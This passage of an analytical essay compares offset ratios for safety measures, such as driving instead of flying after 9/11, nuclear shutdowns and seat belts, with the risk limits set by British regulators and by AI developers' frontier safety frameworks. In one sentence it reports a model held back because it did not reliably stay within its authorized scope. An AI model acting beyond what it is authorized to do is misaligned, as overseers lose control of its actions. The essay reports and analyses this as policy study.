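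The bigger problem is that some of the extra deaths may not have involved people who would otherwise have flown. A critical comment, *Dread Risk, September 11, and Fatal Traffic Accidents: An Example of the Ecological Fallacy?*, points out that national totals cannot show who the dead were or why they were driving. The pattern of deaths also fits poorly with people simply driving instead of flying. Sivak and Flannagan found that local roads accounted for 45% of the increase in deaths and that pedestrians and cyclists bore a disproportionate share. On rural interstates, miles driven were 4% higher than expected, but deaths were only 1% higher. Some people who gave up a flight may have taken their family on a shorter car trip.

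The increase in driving is also too small to explain the higher totals. Americans drove about 2% more than the earlier trend would suggest, at a time when about 42,000 people a year died on the roads. At the usual death rate, 2% more driving would add about 840 deaths, roughly half of Gigerenzer's figure. Driving may have become more dangerous. *Driving under the influence (of stress)* reports a significant rise in deaths in the Northeast, near the attacks, and more fatal accidents in which police cited someone for alcohol or drugs. Any deaths caused by stress would result from the attacks rather than from the decision to avoid flying.

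Gigerenzer compares his figure of 1,595 road deaths with the 256 people he counts as killed aboard the four planes. This comparison shows the scale of the harm. An offset ratio would instead compare the road deaths with the later deaths people avoided by staying off planes, because the 256 had died before anyone decided to drive.

The risk of a single trip gives a better answer and does not depend on the disputed totals. Gigerenzer reports that driving 12 miles is about as likely to kill someone as taking a nonstop flight. A 600-mile drive is therefore about 50 times as dangerous as the flight it replaces, an offset ratio of about 50. The ratio would be lower for someone who stayed on the safest highways. In October 2001, nobody knew whether more hijackings would follow, so a traveller could reasonably have thought flying was more dangerous than usual, but it would have had to be about 50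 times as dangerous as usual for the drive to be safer.

Avoiding a dread risk does not always have this effect, because the harm depends on what people do instead. In March 2004, terrorists bombed commuter trains in Madrid and killed about 200 people. Spaniards took fewer trains for two months, but *Avoiding the Death Risk of Avoiding a Dread Risk* reports that road deaths did not rise. Gigerenzer suggests this was because Spain had less of a car culture, better public transport and decades of experience with terrorism. After the London bombings of July 2005, people rode the Underground less and cycled more, and about 15% more cyclists than expected were injured or killed over six months.

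### Screening every bag

A safety rule can also move travelers from planes to cars by making flying less convenient. Before the attacks, American airports screened about 5% of checked bags for explosives. Congress then required them to screen every checked bag by the end of 2002. *The Impact of Post-9/11 Airport Security Measures* (Blalock, Kadiyali and Simon, 2007) measured how many passengers the screening deterred.

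Their comparison is unusually good because airports began screening bags at different times, so the researchers could compare changes in passenger numbers at airports with and without screening. Passengers changing planes provided a further check, since their bags were screened only at the first airport. The number of passengers starting a journey fell by about 6%, and by 9% at the fifty busiest airports, while the number changing planes did not fall. At the busiest airports, the drop was about 16% for trips of under 500 miles, where driving is easiest.

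The estimate of road deaths is much weaker:

3.2 million trips not taken × 2.7 boardings per trip × 15 road deaths per million boardings ≈ 129 deaths

The figure of 15 comes from the researchers' study of driving after the attacks, and it looks high. It implies about 40 deaths per million cancelled round trips. American roads killed about 1.5 people per 100 million vehicle miles at the time, so each cancelled trip would have had to add about 2,700 vehicle miles. The median round trip in the data was about 2,400 miles. Almost every passenger would therefore have had to drive the whole way alone, but the drop in flying was largest on short trips, and some people surely stayed at home.

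The researchers assign the 129 deaths to the last quarter of 2002. But more than 150 of the country's 429 commercial airports had not started screening by mid-November, so the figure is better read as an estimate for a full quarter in which every airport screened.

Nobody has measured how many deaths the screening prevented, and the researchers say that the harm they estimated must be weighed against this benefit. If their estimate is right, screening would have prevented as many deaths as it caused only if it stopped the bombing of one airliner with about 130 people on board in each quarter that the drop in passengers lasted. The researchers expected the drop to shrink as airports reduced the delays, but could not measure its size after the first quarter of 2003, because no airports without screening were left for comparison.

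Airports could avoid much of this harm without giving up the screening. By the end of 2003, seven airports had machines that checked bags out of sight after passengers handed them over at the counter, which added no delay.

### Closing nuclear power stations

In March 2011, a tsunami struck the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear power station in Japan and caused a meltdown. Within 14 months, Japan had shut down all its reactors, which had supplied more than 30% of its electricity. Power companies burned more imported coal, gas and oil, and electricity became more expensive. Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi (2019), in *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle*, asked whether people then heated their homes less and died of cold.

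Neidell and colleagues studied Japan's 21 largest cities from 2007 to 2014, mainly by comparing the same city in the same month of different years. Electricity prices rose 38% in the Tokyo region but only about 15% in regions with little or no nuclear power. Since the government regulated prices, these differences reflected the cost of producing electricity, not household demand. One or two months after prices rose, households used less electricity, especially in winter. Very cold weather killed more people when electricity was expensive. They estimate that higher prices led to at least 1,280 additional deaths between 2011 and 2014 in these cities, which contain 28% of Japan's population.

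The shutdown may not have caused all of these deaths. World oil prices were also high, and electricity became more expensive even in Okinawa, which had no nuclear power. If 15 percentage points of Tokyo's 38% price rise would have happened anyway, about 40% of that rise had another cause. But the 1,280 deaths do not include any from air pollution caused by burning the extra coal, gas and oil.

Neidell and colleagues extend their estimate to the whole country and conclude that ending nuclear production contributed to more deaths than the accident. A newspaper's survey of local governments attributed 1,232 deaths to the evacuation, and one projection puts eventual deaths from radiation at 130. But the shutdown was meant to reduce the risk of another accident, and it could not undo the first. The abstract of the later version, *The Unintended Effects from Halting Nuclear Power Production* (Neidell,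 Uchida and Veronesi, 2021), leaves out the comparison.

A rough calculation, which is not from the paper, gives a more relevant ratio. Japan had one accident on this scale in about 45 years of running commercial reactors, with a toll of about 1,360, counting evacuation deaths and projected deaths from radiation. At that rate, four more years of operation would cause about 120 deaths on average. The offset ratio is then 1,280/120, or more than 10.

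One accident is weak evidence of the true rate, which could easily be five times as high. That would lower the ratio to about 2. If 40% of the deaths from cold also had another cause, it would fall to about 1.3, still without counting anyone outside the 21 cities. Many opponents of nuclear power fear an accident far deadlier than Fukushima, and a large enough chance of one would bring the ratio below 1. The calculation also leaves out the distress of losing one's home and the cost of abandoned land.

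The evacuation was also a safety measure, and it increased total deaths unless it prevented more than 1,232 deaths from radiation. Officials could reduce deaths in a future accident by planning to move fewer people or to move frail people more carefully.

The government also asked people to save electricity. *Energy Saving May Kill* (He and Tanaka, 2023) compared regions and periods with different savings targets and found that these campaigns increased deaths, particularly on extremely hot days, because people used less air conditioning. Neidell and colleagues had found little effect of heat, but the two results are compatible if prices mainly made people cut back on heating while the campaigns made them cut back on cooling. A government that closes reactors can avoid some of this harm by subsidizing electricity for vulnerable people or by telling them to keep the air conditioning on.

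Germany also closed about half of its nuclear capacity after the Fukushima accident. The economists Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschênes and Akshaya Jha used hourly data on power stations to model how each would have operated if the reactors had stayed open. They found that coal and imported electricity replaced most of the lost nuclear power. In a 2019 working paper, they estimated that the extra air pollution killed about 1,100 people a year. The closures would have had to avert an accident with Fukushima's death toll about every 15 months to prevent as many deaths.

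Jarvis and his colleagues used pollution levels to calculate the deaths instead of finding them in death records, so the estimate depends on how deadly they assumed each unit of pollution to be. They also had to assume how much wind and solar power Germany would have built if it had kept the reactors. Their estimate of the total cost, most of which comes from deaths, was $12 billion a year in the working paper and between €3 billion and €8 billion a year in the version published in 2022. They still conclude that the benefits of closing the reactors were much smaller than the costs.

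In *How Energy Choices After Fukushima Impacted Human Health and the Environment*, Kharecha and Sato estimated that Germany could avoid up to 16,000 premature deaths if it cut back coal power instead of closing its remaining reactors. Someone who wanted to end both coal and nuclear power could have accepted this argument and supported closing the coal stations first. Germany closed its last three reactors in 2023, while it was still burning coal.

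### Whether safer cars make drivers careless

A driver who is less likely to die in a crash has less reason to drive carefully. *Risk compensation* is the tendency of people to take more risks when a measure makes them safer. It can occur even when the safety device works perfectly.

Suppose 80 car occupants and 20 pedestrians die each year in a region where nobody wears a seat belt. A law then makes everyone wear one, and the belt cuts an occupant's chance of dying in a crash by 40%. If people drive as before, occupant deaths fall to 48. If they drive less carefully and have 10% more crashes of every kind, about 53 occupants and 22 pedestrians die. The belts prevent 32 deaths and the less careful driving adds about 7, so the offset ratio is about 0.2. Crashes would have to rise by 47% to cancel the whole benefit.

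The pedestrians in this example are worse off even though the total falls. Seat belts don't protect them, so researchers can look for a rise in pedestrian deaths as one sign of risk compensation.

In the 1960s, the United States began to require seat belts, padded dashboards and other safety features in new cars. Engineering studies implied that deaths would have been about 20% higher without them. In 1975, the economist Sam Peltzman claimed that drivers had offset almost all of this benefit by taking more risks. He fitted a statistical model to yearly death rates from 1947 to 1965, projected it forward and found that about as many people died after the rules as the model predicted. His yearly figures suggested that fewer occupants and more pedestrians were dying, which is consistent with risk compensation, but his comparison between states did not show this pattern.

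The projection is the weak point because nineteen yearly figures cannot reliably separate the effects of income, alcohol, speed and the number of young drivers, several of which changed together. If the model predicted too few deaths for the late 1960s, a real benefit from the rules would not appear in the results.

Alma Cohen and Liran Einav had much better data for their 2003 study of seat-belt laws, because American states adopted the laws in different years. They followed belt use and deaths in every state from 1983 to 1997. They used the changes in belt use that the laws produced, rather than comparing people who wore belts with people who did not, because careful drivers are more likely to buckle up. More belt use led to fewer deaths overall, and they found no significant evidence that it made people drive more carelessly.

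The laws saved fewer lives than the American road safety agency had assumed. Risk compensation could explain the shortfall, but it could also be that the drivers most likely to crash are the least likely to obey the law. Deaths among people outside the car help distinguish these explanations, because risk compensation predicts that they will rise. Cohen and Einav did not find such a rise. Their result is hard to reconcile with Peltzman's claim that risk compensation offset almost all of the benefit, though it does not rule out a small effect.

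Drivers may still compensate for other devices. They soon forget they are wearing a belt, but better brakes or headlights change how the car feels on every trip. Peltzman's result covers a whole package of rules and Cohen and Einav's covers only belts, so applying either one to every device would be a mistake.

### The end of leaded petrol

From the 1920s, oil companies added lead to petrol to make engines run smoothly. Lead damages children's brains and raises adults' risk of heart disease. The United States began to phase out leaded petrol in the 1970s and banned it for road vehicles in 1996. In 2021, Algeria became the last country to stop selling it for cars.

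Between the national surveys of 1976 to 1980 and those of 1988 to 1991, the average amount of lead in Americans' blood fell by 78%. Some of that drop came from changes other than the phase-out of leaded gasoline, such as the decline of lead solder in food cans. The stock-car racing organization NASCAR provides a better test of the fuel's effect, because it was exempt from the ban on leaded gasoline and switched to unleaded fuel only in 2007. Alex Hollingsworth and Ivan Rudik compared races before and after the switch in their 2021 article *The Effect of Leaded Gasoline on Elderly Mortality*. They found that leaded fuel had raised lead levels in the air and in children's blood and had increased deaths among elderly people. Racing takes place in few locations, so the size of the effect may not apply everywhere, but the result supports the view that the fuel itself was doing harm.

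Removing lead from gasoline created some other risks. Refiners needed other ways to keep engines running smoothly, and some used more benzene, which causes cancer. Another additive, MTBE, leaked from storage tanks and contaminated groundwater in parts of the United States. Regulators could limit these chemicals without bringing back lead.

Unleaded petrol also had a large ancillary benefit. Lead ruins catalytic converters, the devices that clean a car's exhaust, so cars could not use them until unleaded petrol was widely available. The converters reduced carbon monoxide and the pollutants that form smog. Making it possible to use them was a main reason American regulators first required filling stations to sell unleaded petrol, so the reduction in lead could equally be considered the ancillary benefit.

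### Comparing the offset ratios

The table includes the airbag figures from the previous section. Each ratio is the harm added, minus any ancillary benefits, divided by the harm removed. A ratio below 0 means that other harms fell overall.

| Offset ratio | Measure | Estimate | Main uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 1 | Driving 600 miles instead of flying | about 50 | How dangerous flying was after the attacks |
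| Above 1 | Closing Japan's reactors | about 10, or 1.3 with assumptions that favour closure | The chance and toll of another accident |
| Above 1 | Closing German reactors | probably well above 1 | The same, and how deadly the pollution was |
| Between 0 and 1 | American car safety rules, according to Peltzman | close to 1 | A projection from 19 years of data |
| Between 0 and 1 | Passenger's airbags, early designs | 0.20 | Much higher for young children |
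| Near 0 | Driver's airbags | 0.01 | The estimate of lives saved |
| Near 0 | Seat-belt laws | no significant offset | A small effect is still possible |
| Below 0 | Ending leaded petrol | no single figure | Harm from the replacement additives |
| Unknown | Screening every checked bag | no estimate | How many bombings it prevented |

The ratios count deaths and leave out most other harms. They also come from different kinds of evidence: the figure for driving compares the risks of one trip, the airbag figures are a government agency's estimates, and the ratio for Japan combines a statistical study with a guess about future accidents. The ratios are therefore too rough for the difference between 10 and 50 to be meaningful, though the difference between 0.01 and 50 is.

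The table also cannot show how often safety measures backfire, because researchers did not choose these cases at random. A measure that backfires is more surprising than one that works, so it attracts more study. If 1 measure in 20 did net harm and researchers were ten times as likely to study a harmful measure as a beneficial one, about a third of the published cases would show a measure that backfired.

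## The risk limits that regulators and AI developers set

Researchers could estimate those offset ratios only after each measure had taken effect, but institutions have to decide in advance. Many do so by setting a limit on risk. How well a limit accounts for the harm of the status quo depends largely on what the institution compares the risk with.

### Three bands of risk in Britain

In 1986, after a public inquiry into the proposed Sizewell B nuclear power station, Sir Frank Layfield recommended that Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) publish guidelines on tolerable levels of nuclear risk. HSE published *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations* in 1988 and revised it in 1992. HSE distinguished tolerating a risk from accepting it, which means being prepared to take it more or less as it is. People who tolerate a risk put up with it for the sake of some benefit, and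 expect someone to keep it under review and reduce it where possible.

In 2001, HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* set out the same approach for hazards in general. HSE sorts them into three bands, with these guidelines for the yearly chance that a hazard kills an exposed person:

| Band | Yearly chance of death | What HSE expects |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable | Above 1 in 1,000 for workers, or 1 in 10,000 for the public | Reduce the risk or stop, whatever the benefits, unless there are exceptional reasons |
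| Tolerable | Between those limits and 1 in a million | Reduce the risk as far as is reasonably practicable |
| Broadly acceptable | Below 1 in a million | Usually nothing more, unless a reasonably practicable measure is available |

"Reasonably practicable" gets its meaning from a 1949 case about whether a mine owner should have secured the roof and sides of an underground road. The Court of Appeal held that an owner may refuse a precaution only if the money, time or trouble it takes is grossly disproportionate to the risk. In its guidance to inspectors, HSE treats this as a bias towards safety. An owner may have to spend more on a precaution than its benefits are worth, and more still when the risk is high. The particular owner's ability to pay makes no difference.

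HSE based the limits largely on risks that people already faced. It chose 1 in 1,000 for workers because that was about the most that any large group of British workers ordinarily accepted. Only fishermen and small groups such as divers faced more. HSE thought the limit for the public should be at least ten times stricter, and noted that this matched the average risk of dying in a traffic accident. This is the bootstrapping that Fischhoff and colleagues criticized. If mines had been more dangerous, HSE could have set a looser limit.

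HSE follows the limit rule above the upper limit, apart from the rule's exceptions. But it acknowledges that these limits "rarely bite". In 1999–2000, about 1 in 21,000 construction workers died at work, roughly a twentieth of what the limit would allow. Most decisions therefore fall in the middle band, where inspectors compare taking a precaution with continuing without it.

Inspectors also have to count any risk that a precaution transfers to other people. If a fan clears fumes from a workshop by blowing them into the street, HSE subtracts the harm to the public from the fan's benefit. Screens on scaffolding protect pedestrians from falling objects, but the workers who put them up might fall. HSE would reject the screens if, even with proper controls, the risk to the workers was greater than the risk to pedestrians.

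The UK's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) told the public that there is no such thing as "nil risk", and that people who avoid one risk are usually choosing others. It gives the example of electricity, which kills about one person in a million each year but saves many more by heating homes and running life-support machines.

The nuclear limits still don't include a comparison with coal or gas. HSE left it to Parliament and the public to weigh nuclear power's risks against its benefits. That is reasonable, since a safety inspector has no mandate to choose a country's energy supply. But a nuclear station could then fail HSE's test even if the coal station it would replace kills more people, and someone outside HSE would have to point that out.

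### Stricter limits for new hazards

Michael Barnes, who led a later inquiry into a proposed nuclear station at Hinkley Point, thought the station's risk to any member of the public should be no more than 1 in 100,000 a year. HSE kept its general limit of 1 in 10,000 for large industrial plants but adopted Barnes's figure as the benchmark for new nuclear stations, because a new station could broadly achieve it. Britain already had about 35 power reactors, which engineers had designed without modern quality assurance or numerical risk estimates. HSE described the risk from these reactors as "one which exists and is accepted", subject to a continuing review of one older type.

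HSE similarly advises planners against most new homes near chemical plants where the yearly risk of death would be above 10 in a million. For people who already live near a plant, the risk becomes unacceptable only above ten times that level. HSE explains that refusing permission for new homes costs little compared with making an existing development safer.

Dam engineers adopted the same distinction between existing and new structures. In its 2003 guidelines, the Australian National Committee on Large Dams (ANCOLD) used a limit of 1 in 10,000 a year for existing dams and 1 in 100,000 a year for new ones. Water Power Magazine's *Tolerable loss of life criteria from various organisations* also lists a tenfold difference in the Netherlands.

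| Hazard | Yearly limit if it exists already | Yearly limit if it is new |
|---|---|---|
| British nuclear power stations | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| British homes near chemical plants | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Australian dams | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Dutch facilities | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |

An existing dam can even stay in use when it exceeds its risk limit, although nobody would build a new dam with the same risk. The US Army Corps of Engineers (USACE) sorts its dams into five classes by urgency. USACE (2014) describes the risk to life in the three most urgent classes as unacceptable except in unusual or extraordinary circumstances. Because money is short, these dams wait in queues for studies and repairs while their operators take interim precautions.

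The American dam and levee limits also depend on what the agencies compare the risk with. The US Bureau of Reclamation's *Governance and Guidelines* (2019) gives 1 in 10,000 a year as the usual guideline, with the aim of keeping dams from raising anyone's chance of death much above the background level. USACE (2019) justifies the same figure for levees by citing annual mortality rates. But background levels vary greatly with age. In the British figures HSE published in 2001, an extra risk of 1 in 10,000 would raise the yearly chance of death by less than 1% for a man aged 65 to 74. For a girl aged 5 to 14, the same extra risk would nearly double that chance, from 115 in a million to 215.

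A dam's classification also leaves out some of the danger downstream. USACE counts only the deaths that a breach or malfunction would add to those that would occur anyway. If a dam works as designed but must release enough water to flood a town, USACE assesses that risk and tells people about it, but does not use it to classify the dam. This makes sense for deciding which dams to repair, but a resident who wants to know whether it is safe to live there needs to know the total risk.

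### Whether the cost of retrofitting justifies the difference

The usual defence of laxer limits for existing hazards is that changing something costs more than building it properly from the start. ANCOLD (1998) cited the cost of making every existing dam meet lower limits. HSE adds that a precaution at an old plant may have few years left in which to save anyone, and that installing it can itself be dangerous.

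Suppose a blast wall at a chemical plant would prevent one death every 50 years. The wall would cost £1 million to build into a new plant and £2 million to add to an old one. HSE valued preventing a death at about £1 million in 2001. HSE has no formula for when a cost becomes grossly disproportionate, so suppose the threshold is three times the benefit.

| | New plant | Old plant |
|---|---|---|
| Years of use left | 40 | 5 |
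| Deaths the wall would prevent | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Most the owner must spend | £2.4 million | £0.3 million |
| Cost of the wall | £1 million | £2 million |
| Must the owner build it? | yes | no |

The neighbours of the old plant are as vulnerable as those of the new one, but £2 million would probably save more of them if it were spent on another precaution. This argument for not building the wall is sound if the plant closes in five years. But if the owner extends its life by another five years each time the closing date arrives, the plant could run for 40 years without a wall. If the owner had admitted at the start that the plant would run that long, the wall would have been compulsory.

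The defence also doesn't explain why a regulator should stop anyone from replacing an old dam with a safer one. It only explains why the regulator might let the old dam keep a risk of 1 in 10,000. Suppose the best affordable replacement has a risk of 1 in 50,000. It fails the 1 in 100,000 limit for new dams, so the old dam stays, and the people below it face five times the risk they would face from the replacement. A regulator could avoid this by exempting any replacement that is safer than the old dam, as long as no better design is available at a reasonable price.

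The American lawyer Peter Huber criticized this pattern in *The Old-New Division in Risk Regulation* (1983). He observed that American regulators usually set standards for old hazards but screened new ones before anyone could use them. An agency has to justify interfering when it sets a standard, but under screening the company has to show that its product is safe enough, and the old hazard continues while the agency decides. Huber argued that regulation therefore favours old risks over new ones, even though new technologies are often safer than those they would replace.

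His argument is strongest when the new thing replaces an old one, but a new chemical plant on an empty site may only add to the danger nearby. Screening also catches a hazard before companies and customers depend on it, when it is easiest to stop.

### The limits that AI developers state

AI developers mostly set their own limits. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, companies promised to publish frameworks for managing catastrophic risks, such as an AI model that helps someone make a biological weapon. In *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (February 2025), Siméon Campos and colleagues proposed that each framework begin with a risk tolerance, which states the probability and severity of harm the company would accept. The company would then estimate how its models could cause that harm and work out how good its safeguards must be at each level of capability. If it could not make them that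 good, it would pause.

In an invented example, a company will accept at most a 1 in 10,000 chance a year that its model helps someone carry out an attack that kills 1,000 people. It expects 20 serious attempts a year. It thinks that each would have a 1 in 1,000 chance of success if the model gave its full help, and no chance otherwise. Without safeguards, the risk is about

20 × 1/1,000 = 1 in 50 a year

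That is 200 times the tolerance, so the safeguards must stop all but 1 in 200 attempts to get help. Testers can check a figure like that, unlike a promise to avoid "severe" harm.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the frameworks that twelve companies had published by then against 65 criteria taken from this proposal. Overall scores ranged from 8% to 34%. Scores for stating a risk tolerance were lower, with Meta at 22%, OpenAI at 16%, xAI at 13% and almost all the others below 10%.

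Some companies describe the harm they want to prevent. xAI mentions more than a hundred deaths or over $1 billion in damage from certain kinds of attack. OpenAI defines severe harm as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. But neither states what probability of that harm it would accept, and no company expressed its tolerance as a combination of probability and severity. A limit of a thousand deaths is of little use without a probability, because the company might accept a 10% chance of reaching it.

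A low score does not show that a company is careless, because Stelling and colleagues judged only what the frameworks promise, and companies may do more in private, or less. They note that xAI released its Grok 4 model without the evaluation results its framework had promised to share. They also chose a demanding benchmark, based on industries that have managed risk for decades. Campos was one of the assessors. A reader who doubts that AI companies should copy the nuclear industry can reasonably give the overall scores less weight, but the finding that nobody states an acceptable probability doesn't depend on the scoring.

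Companies have some good reasons not to state one. In the example, if there were 200 attempts a year instead of 20, the same safeguards would allow ten times the risk, and nobody knows the true number of attempts. HSE faced a milder form of this problem with the software that shuts down reactors. Engineers could not test every combination of signals, so HSE would not accept claims that such software failed less often than about once in 10,000 demands, and modern stations had to have a simpler backup system. Testing a general-purpose AI model against everything its users might ask is even harder.

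A less respectable reason for leaving limits out is that a company cannot break a limit it has not stated. California can fine large developers up to $1 million for each violation of their own frameworks, so they have an incentive to be vague. A company that develops dangerous models is already accepting some probability of disaster. Even if the estimates are poor, publishing a figure, as Campos and colleagues propose, would let outsiders dispute it and notice if the company later raised it.

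If AI has more than a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing everyone in a given year, it exceeds HSE's limit for a risk imposed on the public. A far higher risk would be acceptable under Bostrom's models because they include the deaths that AI might prevent.

### What marginal risk is marginal to

Some developers take their competitors' models into account when they set limits. In its May 2025 policy, the version that Stelling and colleagues assessed, Anthropic said that it "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards" if another developer had built an equally dangerous model without equivalent protection, because "the incremental increase in risk attributable to us would be small". OpenAI's framework has a similar clause. Meta promised to stop development if its safeguards failed, but only for a model that would "uniquely enable" one of its disaster scenarios, so the promise might not apply if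 other tools could do the same.

This argument is about marginal risk, and the answer depends on the baseline. Suppose the yearly chance of a major attack would be 10 in 10,000 without AI models, is 30 in 10,000 with the models now available, and would be 33 in 10,000 with a new model.

| Baseline | Chance of an attack at the baseline | Marginal risk of the new model |
|---|---|---|
| No AI models | 10 in 10,000 | 23 in 10,000 |
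| Models available two years ago | 15 in 10,000 | 18 in 10,000 |
| Models available now | 30 in 10,000 | 3 in 10,000 |

The right baseline depends on what the decision-maker can change. For a developer deciding alone whether to release its model, the relevant figure is 3, because the other models will still exist if it holds back. This is the comparison rule, and a developer that uses it is right not to claim credit for preventing attacks that would happen anyway. A government that can restrict all the models should also consider the 23, since it could prevent most of that.

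The developer's calculation assumes that its choice does not affect what its competitors do. That assumption fails if they use the same rule. Suppose each company may release a model that is up to 10% riskier than the riskiest one on the market, and each uses its full allowance. After n releases, the risk of the newest model has grown by a factor of 1.1ⁿ:

| Releases | Risk compared with the first model |
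|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 times |
| 5 | 1.6 times |
| 10 | 2.6 times |
| 25 | 10.8 times |

Every company can truthfully say that it added only a little risk. If each compares its model with the average of the latest five, risk rises more slowly, but the tenth release is still about 1.4 times as risky as the original. The rise stops only if the companies measure every release against a fixed baseline, such as the models on the market in a particular year. No framework allows exactly 10%, but a clause that permits any "small" increase also lets risk accumulate if the baseline moves.

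Such a clause also makes safeguards easier to loosen than to restore. Suppose two developers have equally capable models, and the yearly chance of disaster is 1 in 10,000 if both have strict safeguards, 10 in 10,000 if one loosens its safeguards, and 11 in 10,000 if both do. The first developer to loosen its safeguards adds 9 in 10,000, which it could not call a small increase, but the other can then follow and add only 1 in 10,000. If either one then restored its safeguards alone, the risk would fall only from 11 to 10 in 10,000, which hardly seems worth the expense. Both would have to restore them to bring the risk back to 1 in 10,000.

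Stelling and colleagues warn that measuring risk against competitors could weaken standards across the industry. The practice also conflicts with ordinary risk management as Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues describe it in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026). An organization normally sets its criteria for acceptable risk first, then estimates the risk and compares the two. A developer that measures itself against competitors cannot know its criterion in advance, because another company may change it by releasing a model. Ziosi and colleagues list conflicts with established risk management as one type of open problem, alongside a lack of scientific consensus and poor implementation of what experts already agree on.

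British employers cannot rely on their competitors in this way. HSE warns that even a practice that a whole industry follows may not reduce risk as far as is reasonably practicable.

### Pausing when ahead, and pausing when a test fails

In February 2026, Semafor reported that Anthropic had dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Under its revised policy, the company would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

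The policy requires a company to pause only when it has a long lead and can pause without losing its position. But the size of a lead does not indicate how dangerous a model is. If three companies with this policy were within weeks of one another, none would have to pause, even if their models were all equally dangerous and their safeguards inadequate. The policy would then offer the least protection when competition was closest, which is also when companies are most tempted to cut corners.

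OpenAI made a different kind of decision in September 2026, when it shelved the public release of a model called GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, according to a Reuters report citing the Wall Street Journal. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within its authorized scope. This standard is absolute because the model would have failed it regardless of what other companies had released.

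The OpenAI framework that Stelling and colleagues assessed lets the company take account of its competitors, so one decision does not make its policy absolute. Anthropic's policy does not fully predict its behaviour either. The company said in an August 2026 post that it had paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. The same month, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in part of its own training, according to Axios.

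An absolute standard can also neglect the status quo. While a company holds back a new model, its customers go on using the old one. If the old model takes unauthorized actions more often than the new one, the delay does harm unless the company also restricts the old model. But if the new model is more capable, its unauthorized actions may do more damage, and the delay could be right even if those actions are rarer. If the company published test results for both models, outsiders could judge whether the delay was justified.

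### If one developer stops

In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025), Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West argue that AI companies and some AI safety organizations use a supposed arms race and speculative fears of extinction to justify looser risk limits. Their main concern is military AI. They point out that defence and nuclear systems already have to meet established risk thresholds, and they think AI models in the same roles should meet them too. They also object that companies are deciding how much danger other people must accept, when the public should decide through democratic institutions.

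Developers reply that a company that stops alone merely hands the work, and the risk, to others who may be less careful. In the terms of risk tradeoff analysis, stopping is a safety measure with a countervailing risk. Let s be the share of the abandoned work that competitors would do instead, and k how dangerous their version of it would be compared with the company's own. Then

offset ratio = s × k

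| Share of the work that competitors take over | Competitors equally dangerous | 1.5 times as dangerous | Twice as dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.0 |
| 80% | 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.6 |
| 100% | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 |

The developers' argument is sound whenever the ratio is above 1. It has the same form as the argument against driving 600 miles to avoid a flight. But anyone can look up the death rates for driving and flying, while the main estimates of s and k come from companies that profit from continuing.

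The argument also cannot justify every developer continuing. Suppose there are only two developers, each of which would take over 80% of the other's work if the other stopped. If the second is 1.5 times as dangerous as the first, the first has an offset ratio of 1.2 and should continue. The second has a k of 1/1.5 and a ratio of about 0.53, so it should stop. Each may believe that it is the safer one, but they cannot both be right. Unless each would take over all of the other's work, at least one of them would reduce the risk by stopping.

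The formula leaves out how competitors respond. If one company's pause persuades others to pause, or a government to act, s falls. If competitors speed up to take advantage of the pause, they may take less care, which would raise k. A company could also make its pause conditional on others joining it, which would answer the objection that pausing gives ground to less careful competitors. But if every company waits for the others to go first, none will pause.

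Khlaaf and West's objection about who decides would hold even if the companies' estimates were right. HSE took a similar view of nuclear power, writing that final judgements about tolerable risk belong to the people who bear it, not to experts alone. Stelling and colleagues found almost no sign that AI companies sought outside guidance on their risk tolerances.

A limit on total risk would remove developers' incentive to use their competitors' risks as an excuse for their own. In 1988, HSE suggested such a limit for a whole programme of modern reactors, which together should cause no more than one considerable accident in 10,000 years. If 20 reactors shared that allowance equally, each would get 1 in 200,000 a year. An operator who wanted more could not justify it by pointing to the other reactors, because their risk would use up the same allowance. By 1992, HSE found it difficult or impossible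 to say how many reactors such a limit would permit, partly because nobody knew the risks of future designs. It decided to apply a limit to each plant instead. A regulator who wanted to cap the total risk from AI would know even less about future designs, and would need authority over developers in several countries.
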